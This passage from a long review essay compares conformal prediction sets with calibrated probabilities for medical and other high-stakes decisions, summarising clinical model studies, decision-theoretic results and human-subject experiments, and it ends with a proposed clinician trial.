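In *Enhancing Patient Selection in Sepsis Clinical Trials Design*, Yang, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) built a model to find patients who would stay ill long enough for a trial drug to help them. It predicted whether a patient with sepsis would die within 48 hours, recover, or remain persistently ill. They developed it on 9,135 patients from one Boston hospital and tested it on 3,743 patients from a database covering 208 US hospitals. The conformal version allowed error rates of 15 percent for patients who recovered and 25 percent for each of the other two classes.

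The table shows the results for persistently ill patients:

| | Boston, one label | Boston, conformal sets | Other hospitals, one label | Other hospitals, conformal sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True outcome missed | 41.5% | 23.5% | 53.7% | 31.0% |
| Correct single label | 58.5% | 45.6% | 46.3% | 22.9% |
| Several labels, including the true one | – | 31.0% | – | 46.1% |

Errors fell a great deal, but much of the reduction came from lists with several outcomes, while the ordinary model had to name exactly one outcome for each person. The study didn't include a calibrated probability with a rule for abstaining.

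The published counts allow a rough check across all three outcomes. Leaving out patients whose list held the true outcome and at least one other, the conformal version was right for 78 percent of the Boston patients, compared with 75 percent for the ordinary model on everyone. In the other hospitals, both figures were 64 percent. Setting aside 31 percent of those patients therefore brought no visible gain in accuracy on the rest. (The true figures for single-label lists may be slightly higher, because the errors can include lists with two wrong outcomes.)

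The coverage guarantee also failed outside Boston. The error rate was 31 percent for persistently ill patients, against a limit of 25 percent, and 22 percent for those who recovered, against a limit of 15 percent. When plotted, observed error rates stayed close to the permitted rates in Boston but not in the other hospitals. Stricter limits came closer to being met. With a 10 percent limit for every class, the overall error rate in the other hospitals was 10.3 percent, but for 74 percent of patients the prediction listed several outcomes, including the true one.

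Yang and colleagues argue that these longer lists are still useful. They report that 71 percent of patients given the list {rapid death, persistently ill} at the other hospitals were persistently ill. That figure excludes patients who were given the same list and recovered, so a trial recruiter would probably find a lower share.

### Multiple sclerosis visits from one registry

Parakkal Sreenivasan, Vaivade and colleagues (2025) had much better results in *Conformal prediction enables disease course prediction and allows individualized diagnostic uncertainty*, which used Swedish registry data to distinguish relapsing multiple sclerosis from the later progressive form. But they didn't test a shift, because their 3,595 test patients came from the same registry as the training and calibration patients.

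At 93 percent confidence, the prediction sets contained only the wrong form at 7.3 percent of the 28,323 visits and both forms at 0.5 percent, so the output was almost the same as an ordinary classifier's. At 99 percent confidence, errors fell to 1.3 percent of visits, but the sets contained both forms at 18 percent. The main results include no comparison with calibrated probabilities.

Parakkal Sreenivasan and colleagues write that conformal prediction is a robust way to address shifts in data over time. Their experiment doesn't support this, and the sepsis and supply-chain results are evidence against it. They also warn that the model may do worse on patients from other countries and that drift would require recalibration.

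### Slides from the wrong organ

*Implementing Trust in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer Diagnosis* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes TRUECAM, a system that distinguishes two types of lung cancer on microscope slides. It combines a network that estimates its own uncertainty, a filter for uninformative parts of the slide, and a conformal step. At 95 percent coverage, the system reduced the number of misdiagnosed patients from 14 to fewer than 4 and gave both labels to about 15 patients.

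The baseline of 14 errors again came from a model that couldn't abstain. Zhang and colleagues also added the conformal step to an ordinary network and to one that estimates uncertainty by randomly switching off units. TRUECAM's network gave more correct single labels than the other two, but since all three had the conformal step, the advantage came from the network. Zhang and colleagues write that methods such as temperature scaling can't abstain, but they didn't test such a method with a cut-off for abstaining.

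The most useful test for deployment added an equal number of patients with cancers from other organs to the lung cancer patients. Coverage fell to 47.8 percent, against a target of 95. A drop of about half would be expected, because a list that can contain only two lung cancers is always wrong for a patient with neither, whatever threshold is chosen. Calibrated probabilities for the same two labels would also fail, since they must add up to 1 even for a slide of another organ.

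The system therefore needs a separate check that rejects such slides before they reach the classifier. Zhang and colleagues built one that uses the network's confidence. When set to catch 99 percent of the slides from other organs, it also rejected 39 percent of the genuine lung slides. A looser check lets more slides from other organs through, and TRUECAM then compensates by giving both labels to more patients.

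## Which decisions each kind of output supports

A doctor choosing a treatment may have a probability for each diagnosis or a list of possible diagnoses, called a prediction set. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]* (Simeone, 2026) shows that the information the doctor needs depends on the goal. Minimizing the average loss requires the probabilities, but a doctor who wants a limit on the loss that holds in, say, 95 percent of cases can do as well with a suitable prediction set as with the probabilities.

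### One set, several possible actions

With calibrated probabilities and known losses, the doctor picks the action with the smallest expected loss. Hullman and colleagues point out that a prediction set gives no such rule to a risk-neutral person, who minimises average loss, because it doesn't show which of its labels are more likely. They describe several ways people might use a set, which can lead to different actions.

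Suppose a patient gets the set {A, B} at 90 percent coverage, and the choice is among the three drugs from earlier. The right drug has a loss of 0, the wrong one 10, and the broad drug 4 whatever the diagnosis. Suppose also that 70 percent of all patients have A, 10 percent have B and 20 percent have C, but that among past patients who got the set {A, B}, 25 percent had A, 65 percent B and 10 percent C.

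| How the doctor reads {A, B} | Chances of A, B and C | Best drug, with its expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| A and B are equally likely, and C is impossible | 0.50, 0.50, 0 | Broad drug, 4 |
| A and B share 90 percent, in proportion to how common they are overall | 0.79, 0.11, 0.10 | Drug for A, 2.1 |
| The clinic's records for this list apply | 0.25, 0.65, 0.10 | Drug for B, 3.5 |

Only the third reading uses the true frequencies. A doctor who adopts it is in effect turning the list back into calibrated probabilities by grouping patients by the list they received. The doctor's choice does not directly use the coverage guarantee. There are also fewer records for each list as labels are added, since three diagnoses allow 7 non-empty lists and 20 allow more than a million.

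Hullman and colleagues don't conclude that clinics should avoid sets, because people may not use probabilities in the ideal way either. A small set can also save effort when there are 1,000 possible labels and no time to consider them all. The researchers cite interviews in which clinicians described using sets to rule out conditions that would make a treatment dangerous and to identify patients who should stay in hospital.

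### The worst-case rule

Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, identify a user for whom the set does determine an action. For each patient x, this person chooses an action a(x) and a limit v(x) on the loss, such that

P(loss(a(X), Y) ≤ v(X)) ≥ 1 − α,

and wants the limits to be as low as possible on average. In finance, the limit that an action meets with probability 1 − α is its value at risk.

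According to the theorem, the best policy is to choose the action with the smallest worst loss over the labels in the set when the person knows only the sets and their marginal coverage, and α is below 0.5. For {A, B}, the drugs for A and B each have a worst loss of 10 and the broad drug has a worst loss of 4, so the doctor gives the broad drug.

"Best" here means having the best guarantee across all distributions that are compatible with the coverage. The proof has two steps:

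1. Imagine that every patient is identical, and that their true diagnosis is always the listed one for which the chosen action is worst. The lists are then always right, so this world is compatible with the coverage. No policy can therefore promise a limit below the smallest worst loss for that list.
2. The worst-case rule achieves this limit. The loss can exceed the worst loss on the list only if the true diagnosis is missing from it, which happens to at most a fraction α of patients.

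This shows that no policy has a better guarantee, but others can match it. The guarantee is only as good as the limit for the hardest list, so a policy could choose somewhat worse actions for easier lists without weakening the guarantee.

A second theorem shows that when the true probabilities are known, this person gives up nothing by using sets, provided that the sets suit the purpose. Such sets can be built from the best possible policy, which gives each patient an action and a limit on its loss. Each patient's set contains every label for which the action's loss stays within the limit. These sets have the required coverage, and the worst-case rule does at least as well with them as the original policy. Andrews and Chen (2025), in *Certified Decisions*, independently found a similar result in economics. For any recommended action with a loss bound that holds with probability 1 − α, a worst-case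 decision over some confidence set does at least as well.

Unlike LAC or APS lists, such lists depend on the losses. Kiyani and colleagues build them with an algorithm called Risk-Averse Calibration (RAC), which takes the model's probabilities and the user's losses and adjusts the lists on calibration data to guarantee coverage. Two clinics with different losses therefore need different lists. Kiyani and colleagues leave open whether one output could serve many risk-averse users, as calibrated probabilities can serve many risk-neutral ones.

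### Two patients with the same set

Suppose missing a disease has a loss of 9 and treating a healthy patient has a loss of 1. A label enters the prediction set if its probability is at least 0.05. One patient has a 0.06 probability of disease and another has 0.45, so both get the set {disease, healthy}.

| Probability of disease | Expected loss if treated | Expected loss if not treated | Lowest expected loss | Worst-case rule |
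|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 0.94 | 0.54 | Wait | Treat |
| 0.45 | 0.55 | 4.05 | Treat | Treat |

The worst loss is 1 with treatment and 9 without it, so a doctor who follows the worst-case rule treats both patients. If the first patient's 0.06 probability of disease is accurate, treating that patient adds 0.40 to the expected loss.

If the model is miscalibrated and the first patient's true risk is 0.20, the expected loss is 1.8 for waiting and 0.8 for treatment. A doctor who trusts the model's estimate of 0.06 would wait, even though treatment has the lower expected loss.

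The set prevented that mistake only because 0.06 was above the cut-off. If the model had given 0.03 to a patient with a true risk of 0.20, the set would have been {healthy} and the doctor would have waited under either rule. Marginal coverage allows this if such errors are rare enough overall. Post-hoc calibration could also have prevented the mistake by raising 0.06 to 0.20, which is above the treatment threshold of 0.10. Even a doctor who only suspects miscalibration should treat if there seems to be more than a 29 percent chance that the risk is 0.20 rather than 0.06, because the average risk is then above 0.10.

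With two labels and these sets, the worst-case rule means treating everyone with a probability of at least 0.05. Minimising expected loss gives the same cut-off if a miss is 19 times as bad as a needless treatment. Choosing the error rate therefore implicitly sets how much worse a miss is than a needless treatment. The cut-off also stays at 0.05 whether a miss has a loss of 2 or 900, because the rule depends only on which action has the smaller worst loss.

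### Costly labels outside the set

The worst-case rule ignores any label that is missing from the set, however much harm it could do. Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, correct this for people who care about expected loss. They consider every distribution that gives the set a probability of at least 1 − α, and prove that an action's highest possible expected loss is

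worst loss inside the set + α × max(0, worst loss outside − worst loss inside).

The best action minimizes this total. Suppose α = 0.05 and a patient's prediction set is {healthy}. Waiting has a worst loss of 0 inside the set and 9 outside it, for a total of 0.45. Treatment has a total of 1, so the doctor should wait. If a miss had a loss of 99 instead of 9, the total for waiting would be 4.95 and the doctor should treat.

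In that case, however, the doctor should treat every patient, whatever their list, so the lists no longer help. With calibrated probabilities, the doctor could still avoid treating anyone whose risk is below 0.01. The formula also assumes that coverage holds for each individual patient, which no useful method can guarantee in general. In practice, Wang and Dobriban apply the formula to sets with marginal coverage.

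Both groups tested their methods on chest X-rays labelled as normal, pneumonia, COVID-19 or lung opacity. The possible actions were to do nothing, give antibiotics, quarantine the patient or order more tests. Kiyani and colleagues compared RAC with a policy that minimised expected loss using calibrated probabilities. That policy had the best average utility but did nothing for more than 60 percent of the COVID-19 patients. At α = 0.02, RAC reduced that share to below 10 percent, while average utility fell by less than 5 percent.

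The loss table explains much of this result, so the result is weaker evidence for sets than it appears. The table assigns a loss of 10 to doing nothing for a COVID-19 patient and a loss of 6 to ordering more tests for a healthy person. If a patient must have either COVID-19 or a normal scan, doing nothing has the lowest expected loss until the probability of COVID-19 exceeds 43 percent. A hospital that considers the missed cases unacceptable would not choose these losses.

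Wang and Dobriban repeated the test with the losses for severe mistakes multiplied by ten, which lowers that 43 percent to about 6 percent. RAC's average loss then rose sharply at higher error rates. Their method almost eliminated the worst mistakes and came close to the average loss of the policy based on calibrated probabilities. With the original losses, the policy based on probabilities had the lowest average loss, although it made far more of the worst mistakes. These experiments favour calibrated probabilities for someone who wants a low average loss and can state the losses honestly.

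### Information that only the doctor has

A doctor usually knows things about the patient that the model doesn't. Hullman and colleagues point out that calibration then doesn't make it safe to act on the model's probability alone, because a model that is calibrated given the scan may not be calibrated given both the scan and a conversation with the patient.

The first patient's risk could therefore be 0.20 even if the model's output of 0.06 is perfectly calibrated. Suppose the doctor notices a symptom that isn't in the records, and that among patients with this output, the symptom is four times as common in ill people as in healthy ones. The odds of illness then rise from 0.064 to 0.255, and the probability to 0.20. Waiting is the wrong decision for this patient, even though it is right for patients with an output of 0.06 as a whole.

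Prediction sets have the same weakness, since their coverage may be much lower among patients with the symptom. The doctor also can't use Bayes' rule to update a list. To update a probability, the doctor needs to know how informative the symptom is among patients with the same model output. If the symptom usually accompanies something visible on the scan, the model has already taken part of that evidence into account, and the doctor may count it twice.

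As a remedy, Hullman and colleagues describe a prediction calibrated with respect to both the model's estimate and the doctor's. A hospital could record doctors' estimates before they see the model's, then check how many patients with each pair of estimates were ill. If the doctor has no extra information, Hullman and colleagues expect automation to give the best decisions, since people tend to do worse than statistical models using the same data. Liability may still require a doctor to make the final choice, and hospitals often can't tell whether their doctors have useful extra information.

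### Criteria for high-stakes use

Probabilities are preferable when the losses are known, because the doctor can weigh the size of each harm as well as its chance. With two labels, doctors can apply the worst-case rule if they agree that missing a cancer is worse than an unnecessary biopsy, even if they disagree about how much worse. They will then disagree about which error rate to choose instead. RAC needs the full table of losses, and Kiyani and colleagues leave the effect of errors in that table to future work.

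A large number of labels makes full calibration impractical, since the data it requires grow exponentially. A risk-neutral user can manage with less. Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts*, study decision calibration, the weaker property that Zhao and colleagues proposed. It requires the model's errors to average out among the patients who receive each action:

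E[1{action = a} × (Y − p̂(X))] = 0, for every action a.

Here Y is a vector with 1 for the true label and 0 for the others, and p̂(X) is the model's vector of probabilities. With 1,000 labels and three actions, there are 3,000 averages to check, instead of one for every label and every possible vector. When the equation holds, acting as if the probabilities were correct has the best guaranteed average result of any policy based on them. This is because the policy's expected loss is the same in every world that satisfies the equation, including the one where the probabilities are exactly right and no other policy can beat it. The property has to hold for the user's own actions, so a clinic that adds a new treatment may need to recalibrate.

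Conformal prediction is preferable if errors must stay below a stated rate on average over patients, but the requirement may not concern an average. Zhu, Kiyani and colleagues (2026) warn in *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee* that a low average failure rate can include a high rate for one kind of decision. Suppose 90 percent of patients get tablets and 10 percent have surgery, and the loss exceeds its promised limit for 2 percent of the tablet patients and 30 percent of the surgery patients. The overall failure rate is 4.8 percent, which satisfies a requirement of at most 5 percent.

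Zhu and colleagues therefore enforce the limit separately for each action. This is harder than setting a threshold for each age group, because changing the lists also changes which patients get each treatment. The method can be too cautious in borderline cases, where it may fall back on a safe default action. In tests on two real datasets, it lowered the error rates for individual actions and kept utility competitive.

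The option to abstain helps with either output. Simeone treats abstention as another action with its own loss. Suppose the doctor can refer patients to a specialist who always gets the diagnosis right, and each referral has a loss of 0.5. In the two-patient example, referral has the lowest expected loss for probabilities between 0.056 and 0.5, so the doctor should refer both patients. Under the worst-case rule, the doctor refers everyone whose list has both labels, including a patient with a probability of 0.80, even though treating that patient at once would have an expected loss of only 0.20.

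Andrews and Chen offer a guarantee for users who don't trust the probabilities. It applies when losses are scaled to lie between 0 and 1 and a default action, such as referral, has a known loss C. If the user accepts a recommendation only when its loss bound is at most C, and otherwise takes the default action, the expected loss is at most C + α(1 − C). With C = 0.2 and α = 0.05, this limit is 0.24, so relying on the recommendations can add at most 0.04 to the average loss of referring everybody.

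Ben Recht argues that the accuracy of a prediction set hardly matters if the user can fix a bad decision later. Jessica Hullman discusses his argument in her post *When do we expect conformal prediction sets to be helpful?* and replies that a set might still prompt a hurried doctor to consider a diagnosis they would have overlooked. A reader added that in medicine the options left after a wrong diagnosis are usually worse than the original ones.

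Conformal prediction is easier to justify when there is little calibration data. For a 5 percent error rate, it needs only 19 calibration cases to set a finite threshold, although a stable one takes many more. To show with 95 percent confidence that patients with an output near 0.06 have a risk below 0.10, a clinic needs roughly 135 patients in that narrow range, assuming 6 percent of them are ill. Smooth methods such as Platt scaling need fewer cases because they assume a shape for the whole calibration curve.

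The model needs enough training data too. Dünger, Mäusel and colleagues (2025) report in *Uncertainties in outcome modelling in radiation oncology* that guidance on sample size exists for regression models but is scarce for machine learning. They caution that rules of thumb such as ten events per variable may be inadequate. They recommend reducing uncertainty where possible and quantifying the rest openly.

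The last criterion is the user's attitude to risk, though the term "risk-averse" can be misleading here. A user who fears a rare catastrophe can assign it a very large loss, which raises the expected loss of any action that might cause it. Value at risk ignores how bad the worst fraction α of outcomes is. At α = 0.05, a 4 percent chance of death counts no more than a 4 percent chance of a rash. The worst-case rule therefore suits a user who must keep losses within a limit in most cases, but not one who worries mainly about how bad the remaining cases could be.

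## How people decide when shown sets or probabilities

The decision rules so far assume a doctor who reads every number correctly and overlooks nothing on a list. Researchers have studied what real people do mostly by paying online participants to label pictures or short texts with a model's help. There seem to be no published trials in which clinicians used conformal sets, or in which people saw a set together with calibrated probabilities.

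### Conformal sets against a list of three

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered trial with 450 people, 50 for each combination of three tasks and three kinds of help. In the first task, people saw an awkwardly angled photograph of an everyday object for 0.22 seconds and chose its name from 20 options. In the second, they chose one of ten emotions for a Reddit comment, and in the third, they chose one of ten categories for a name in a Wikipedia sentence.

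One group worked alone, one always saw the model's three most likely labels, and one saw a conformal set built with RAPS. The researchers measured how often the three-label list included the correct label on the calibration data and chose the conformal error rate to match. They told the two groups that saw labels what this coverage was. Everyone practised on 20 examples and saw the correct answer after each response.

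| Task | Coverage of the top three | Coverage of the conformal sets | Average conformal set | Effect against the top three | Effect against no help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 95.0% | 94.1% | 1.68 labels | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Emotions | 94.4% | 91.8% | 2.49 labels | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Names | 98.3% | 98.2% | 1.82 labels | 0.7 | 1.0 |

Each effect is the difference in average accuracy divided by the standard deviation between participants, and all six are statistically significant. If accuracy is normally distributed, an effect of 0.4 to 0.7 means that a randomly chosen participant with conformal sets is more accurate than a randomly chosen participant with three-label lists about 61 to 69 percent of the time. In the emotions task, average accuracy was 59.1 percent with conformal sets and 55.4 percent with three-label lists. Conformal sets had no consistent effect on speed.

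Much of the benefit seems to come from sets with only one label. In a follow-up, the researchers used less efficient sets for the emotions task, averaging 2.77 labels, and accuracy fell to 56.9 percent. People did about as well as before on sets of any given size, but fewer sets had only one label.

Cresswell and colleagues withheld the softmax values and the order of the labels, so the trial can't show whether sets are better than probabilities. It also had no group that saw only the model's top label. Someone who copied that label would have outperformed the average participant given sets on two of the three tasks. The top label was right for 67.2 percent of the emotions, eight points better than participants did with sets, and was also right more often than they were on names.

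People recognised objects better than the model did, even without help. But sets tended to make them worse on the objects the model often got wrong, such as batteries and buckets.

### Sets against lists with softmax values

In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) divided 600 participants equally among four displays: no prediction, the top label with its softmax value, the top ten labels with their softmax values, and a RAPS set with 95 percent target coverage. The sets listed labels in order of the model's confidence but omitted the values. Each participant labelled 16 pictures and could choose any of 1,000 labels.

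Four of the pictures were ordinary, and the other 12 had heavy blur, snow or frost added. Half of each kind were "hard", meaning the model gave the true label a probability below about 0.49. The researchers also divided the pictures by whether their sets were relatively small or large. The table shows the estimated accuracy of the participants, with a dash for results that the paper gives only in a chart.

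| Pictures | Average set size | No prediction | Top 1 | Top 10 | RAPS set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, hard, smaller sets | 8 | – | 55.6% | 64.5% | 74.2% |
| Ordinary, hard, larger sets | 52 | – | – | – | 52.8% |
| Corrupted, easy | 5 or 28 | – | 89.6% | 85.7% | 79.5% |
| Corrupted, hard, smaller sets | 30 | 23.6% | 16.9% | 36.3% | 45.1% |
| Corrupted, hard, larger sets | 91 | 52.2% | 40.9% | 30.1% | 51.1% |

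Whether sets help depends more on how difficult a picture is than on whether it is corrupted, although Zhang and colleagues summarise the result as a disadvantage for sets on ordinary pictures and an advantage on corrupted ones. On easy pictures, both ordinary and corrupted, people did better with the top label or the top ten than with sets. The model's top label was right for every easy picture in the experiment, so a longer list could only add wrong options.

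On hard corrupted pictures, the top label was almost always wrong and the top ten often missed the true label, while the sets grew large enough to contain it for 90 percent of the pictures. For the pictures with the largest sets, however, people did just as well with no prediction, so the sets' only benefit was avoiding the harm that the shorter displays caused.

Across all 16 pictures, accuracy was 41 percent without predictions, 63 percent with the top label, 64 percent with the top ten and 66 percent with sets. These averages would change if the researchers had not made half of the pictures hard. Among corrupted pictures, accuracy with sets was about 15 points higher than with the top ten on hard ones and 6 points lower on easy ones. Sets would therefore be more accurate than the top ten only if more than about 29 percent of the pictures were hard, assuming equal numbers with smaller and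 larger sets. Hard pictures would be less common in ordinary use than in the experiment, since the model's top label is right for 82.5 percent of uncorrupted images.

Long sets take effort to search. When people shown sets mislabelled ordinary pictures, the set contained the right label 60 percent of the time. For people shown the top ten predictions, the figure was 80 percent. On hard ordinary pictures, accuracy fell from 74.2 percent with smaller sets to 52.8 percent with larger ones, although coverage was 90 percent for both. This comparison can't isolate the effect of length, because the pictures also differed. On hard corrupted pictures, people did slightly better with the larger sets, probably because those pictures happened to be easier for humans, as the results without predictions suggest.

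The experiment also can't isolate the effect of probabilities, because the displays differed both in length and in whether they included numbers. The softmax values were well calibrated on ordinary pictures but unreliable on corrupted ones, and no participants saw values recalibrated for the corrupted pictures. Zhang and colleagues suggest that future work compare sets against post-hoc calibrated values.

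### Holding people to the set

*Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) tested set size more directly by showing people the same pictures with different sets. The study collected 194,407 answers from 2,751 people, who assigned noisy pictures to 16 categories. People were right 76.0 percent of the time without help, and the model was right 84.8 percent. When the set contained the true label, people were more accurate with smaller sets, except on easy pictures.

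The main comparison was between a strict system, in which people had to choose from the set, and a lenient one, which added an "Other" option that let them choose any label. Both systems allowed any label if the set was empty. The strict system gave higher accuracy at every error rate that might reasonably be used.

This is surprising, because a person restricted to the set must be wrong whenever it omits the true label. But people who are free to choose a label outside the set may also do so when it contains the true one. Suppose a doctor chooses a diagnosis outside the set for 10 patients. The doctor is right about two of them and wrong about the other eight, whose sets contained the correct diagnosis. Restricting the doctor to the sets would turn the two correct diagnoses into errors, so it would raise accuracy if the doctor then got at least three of the eight right.

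Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez explain their result by noting that, under the lenient system, people rarely succeeded when the set missed the true label and more often failed when the set contained it. Those failures include cases where people picked a wrong label from within the set, which restricting people to the set can't prevent, so the counts support the explanation but don't prove it. The strict system also automates the cases where a set has only one label, because it leaves people no choice.

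Under the strict system, accuracy equals coverage multiplied by accuracy on the cases that the sets cover. Lowering the error rate raises coverage but also makes the sets larger, which tends to lower accuracy on the covered cases. The best error rate for people may therefore differ from conventional choices such as 5 or 10 percent.

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez designed an algorithm that learns the best error rate from people's answers. It assumes that someone who finds the right label in a long set would also have found it in any shorter set that contains it. Each answer then gives information about at least half of the error rates not yet checked. With 120 calibration pictures there are 120 possible thresholds, and about seven answers give some information about all of them.

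### Combining people with sets or probabilities

A computer can also use Bayes' rule to combine a model's calibrated probabilities with a person's answer. Suppose the doctor says B for our patient, whose probabilities are 0.48, 0.40 and 0.12 for A, B and C. If this doctor says B for 15 percent of patients with A, 80 percent of those with B and 20 percent of those with C, the probability of B rises to 0.77. The calculation assumes that the doctor and the model make their mistakes independently.

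*Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts* (Paat and Shen, 2025) compares such combinations with conformal sets in a simulation using CIFAR-10H, a collection of 10,000 small pictures with about 50 human labels each. In the paper's own method, several people first give an answer. The method then uses the conformal set to select those whose answers best support the most plausible label. They choose again from the set, and a majority vote decides the result. Each column in the table is for one of three image networks.

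| Method | DenseNet | ResNet | PreResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 96.3% | 92.7% | 94.4% |
| One person's answer combined with calibrated probabilities | 97.8% | 97.2% | 97.6% |
| One person held to a conformal set | 97.7% | 96.6% | 97.1% |
| Several people's answers combined with the model's probabilities | 97.9% | 97.2% | 97.5% |
| Five people selected with conformal sets | 98.5% | 98.5% | 98.1% |

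Combining one person's answer with calibrated probabilities did at least as well as restricting that person to a set. With several people, the new set-based method did best. However, Paat and Shen simulated the choices instead of showing sets to people. They assumed that people confuse the labels in a set in the same proportions as they confuse all ten labels, and that people err independently of each other. The results are therefore better evidence about the algorithms than about how people would behave.

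### What people do with probabilities

Experiments that showed people probabilities without sets have had mixed results. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues tested calibrated and miscalibrated confidence scores with 184 people solving logic puzzles, and found that well-calibrated scores improved accuracy by 20 percent.

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) found no clear benefit from showing people a probability for every option alongside the model's predicted answer. On visual puzzles, people shown probabilities scored 60.5 percent, the highest of the four groups that saw predictions, but the differences weren't significant. On questions from a law school admission test, people scored 47.0 percent with probabilities and 48.5 percent with the predicted answer alone. A written explanation from a language model raised accuracy on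 these questions to 72.5 percent.

Each group had only 20 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The researchers also chose the questions so that the model was right on exactly 60 percent of them, and probabilities calibrated on all questions may not be calibrated on such a selection.

On the visual puzzles, Cohen and colleagues also tried a simple rule that accepts the model's answer if its top two probabilities are far enough apart and otherwise keeps the person's answer. This would have scored 69.5 percent, so the probabilities contained information that people had not fully used. The researchers devised the rule after the experiment and applied it to the same answers, so it may do less well on new ones.

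People may also copy a model's general level of confidence. In *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026), 300 novices estimated the probability that pictures of white blood cells showed cancerous cells. They first judged 100 pictures and learned the answer after each one. They then judged 100 more and, after each one, saw the prediction of a model that was right about 94 percent of the time. Finally, they judged 180 pictures with neither answers nor predictions.

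One group saw the model's original probabilities, which were too cautious given its accuracy. A second saw recalibrated probabilities, which were above 0.9 or below 0.1 for more than 80 percent of the pictures. A third saw only the predicted category. The calibration part of the Brier score, where 0 is perfect, improved from 0.063 to 0.041 in the first group and stayed about the same in the other two. Accuracy rose by roughly three percentage points from about 70 percent in every group.

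The novices began far too confident. The cautious model reduced their confidence, but they didn't learn which cells deserved more of it. This result doesn't support giving decision-makers miscalibrated probabilities, because the experiment tested people after the model was removed. It measured what they had learned, not how well they decided with the model's help. The paper cites earlier work in which making a model's advice more extreme improved the decisions people made with it.

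*Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* also summarises an earlier experiment, *As Confidence Aligns* (2025), which measured people's confidence in predicting incomes before, during and after they worked with a model. Their confidence moved towards the model's average and stayed there afterwards. Most had been overconfident, and their calibration got worse.

### From volunteers to clinicians

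How a model reports uncertainty affects clinicians' decisions. *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction* (2025) randomised clinicians to see predictions from a model that sometimes abstained or from one that never did. Abstaining reduced the harm that inaccurate predictions did to diagnosis and treatment, but it also changed how clinicians traded false positives against false negatives. A set with several labels is a partial abstention, so it could have similar effects, and measuring accuracy alone would not reveal a change in that trade-off.

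Experts also tend to rely on models less than novices do. In a test reported in *A Multimodal Vision Foundation Model for Clinical Dermatology* (2024), generalists changed 28.6 percent of their diagnoses after seeing a model's output, while the dermatology group changed 12.9 percent. The share of cases with the right diagnosis among their top three rose by 16.5 percentage points for generalists and 10.3 for the dermatology group. Experts may likewise gain less from conformal sets than volunteers did.

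The advantage of restricting people to the set seems the least likely to carry over to specialists. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez call their participants experts, but they were online volunteers who were less accurate than the model and had no information beyond the same picture. A specialist who has examined the patient may have good reason to choose a diagnosis outside the set. If the specialist is usually right in such cases, the restriction does harm.

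Long lists are probably a problem for specialists too, since they also have limited time. Specialists may also notice implausible labels that volunteers would not, and may stop consulting the lists if they keep seeing them. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared conformal sets with the labels several medical experts had given the same images. The conformal sets reliably contained the true class but often included unlikely ones too.

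The volunteer studies also gave people unusually good conditions for learning to use a set. Cresswell and colleagues showed participants the correct answer after every response, whereas a doctor may wait weeks to learn the correct diagnosis, or never learn it.

### A trial that would settle the question

Trials with clinicians are feasible. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* randomised 72 physicians, who each assessed six written cases. The University of California, San Francisco has registered a larger trial, *Transforming Clinical Decision Support Systems*, in which 100 clinicians will each assess eight cases of chest pain or breathlessness. They will see probabilities with or without 95 percent confidence intervals, and with or without a Bayesian update that incorporates their own first estimate. Half of the predictions will be deliberately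 misleading. No group will see prediction sets, and the trial had not begun recruiting in May 2026.

A trial could settle the question by comparing five displays from one model: no output, the top label, calibrated probabilities, a conformal set, and the set with the probabilities. Both methods should use the same calibration data. The cases should be consecutive real patients with confirmed diagnoses, because hand-picked cases would invalidate both the coverage guarantee and the calibration. A second batch from another hospital would test the displays under distribution shift.

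The main outcome should be the average harm from the clinicians' decisions, measured with losses that the researchers fix beforehand. Accuracy, time taken and missed dangerous diagnoses would be secondary outcomes. Clinicians should be free to choose diagnoses outside the set, and the researchers should record how often those choices are correct.

To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an increase in accuracy from 70 to 75 percent, a trial needs about 1,250 answers per display if the answers are independent. With five displays, that is 250 clinicians assessing 25 cases each. Every clinician would use all five displays in random order, in blocks of five cases. The confidence they pick up from one display may affect how they use the next. Giving each clinician a single display would avoid this, but differences between clinicians would then add much more noise. If answers from the same clinician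 have a correlation of 0.25, as UCSF assumes, the trial would need about seven times as many clinicians.

Even if a trial succeeds, its calibration may not hold in later use. *conformal prediction and people* (2024), a blog post about the image-labelling experiment by Zhang and colleagues, points out that the researchers calibrated their sets before anyone used them. Once people act on a model's output, the cases it receives may change. For example, if doctors start ordering more tests for patients with long lists of possible diagnoses, the hospital will confirm more diagnoses in those patients, and its new calibration data will no longer match the old.
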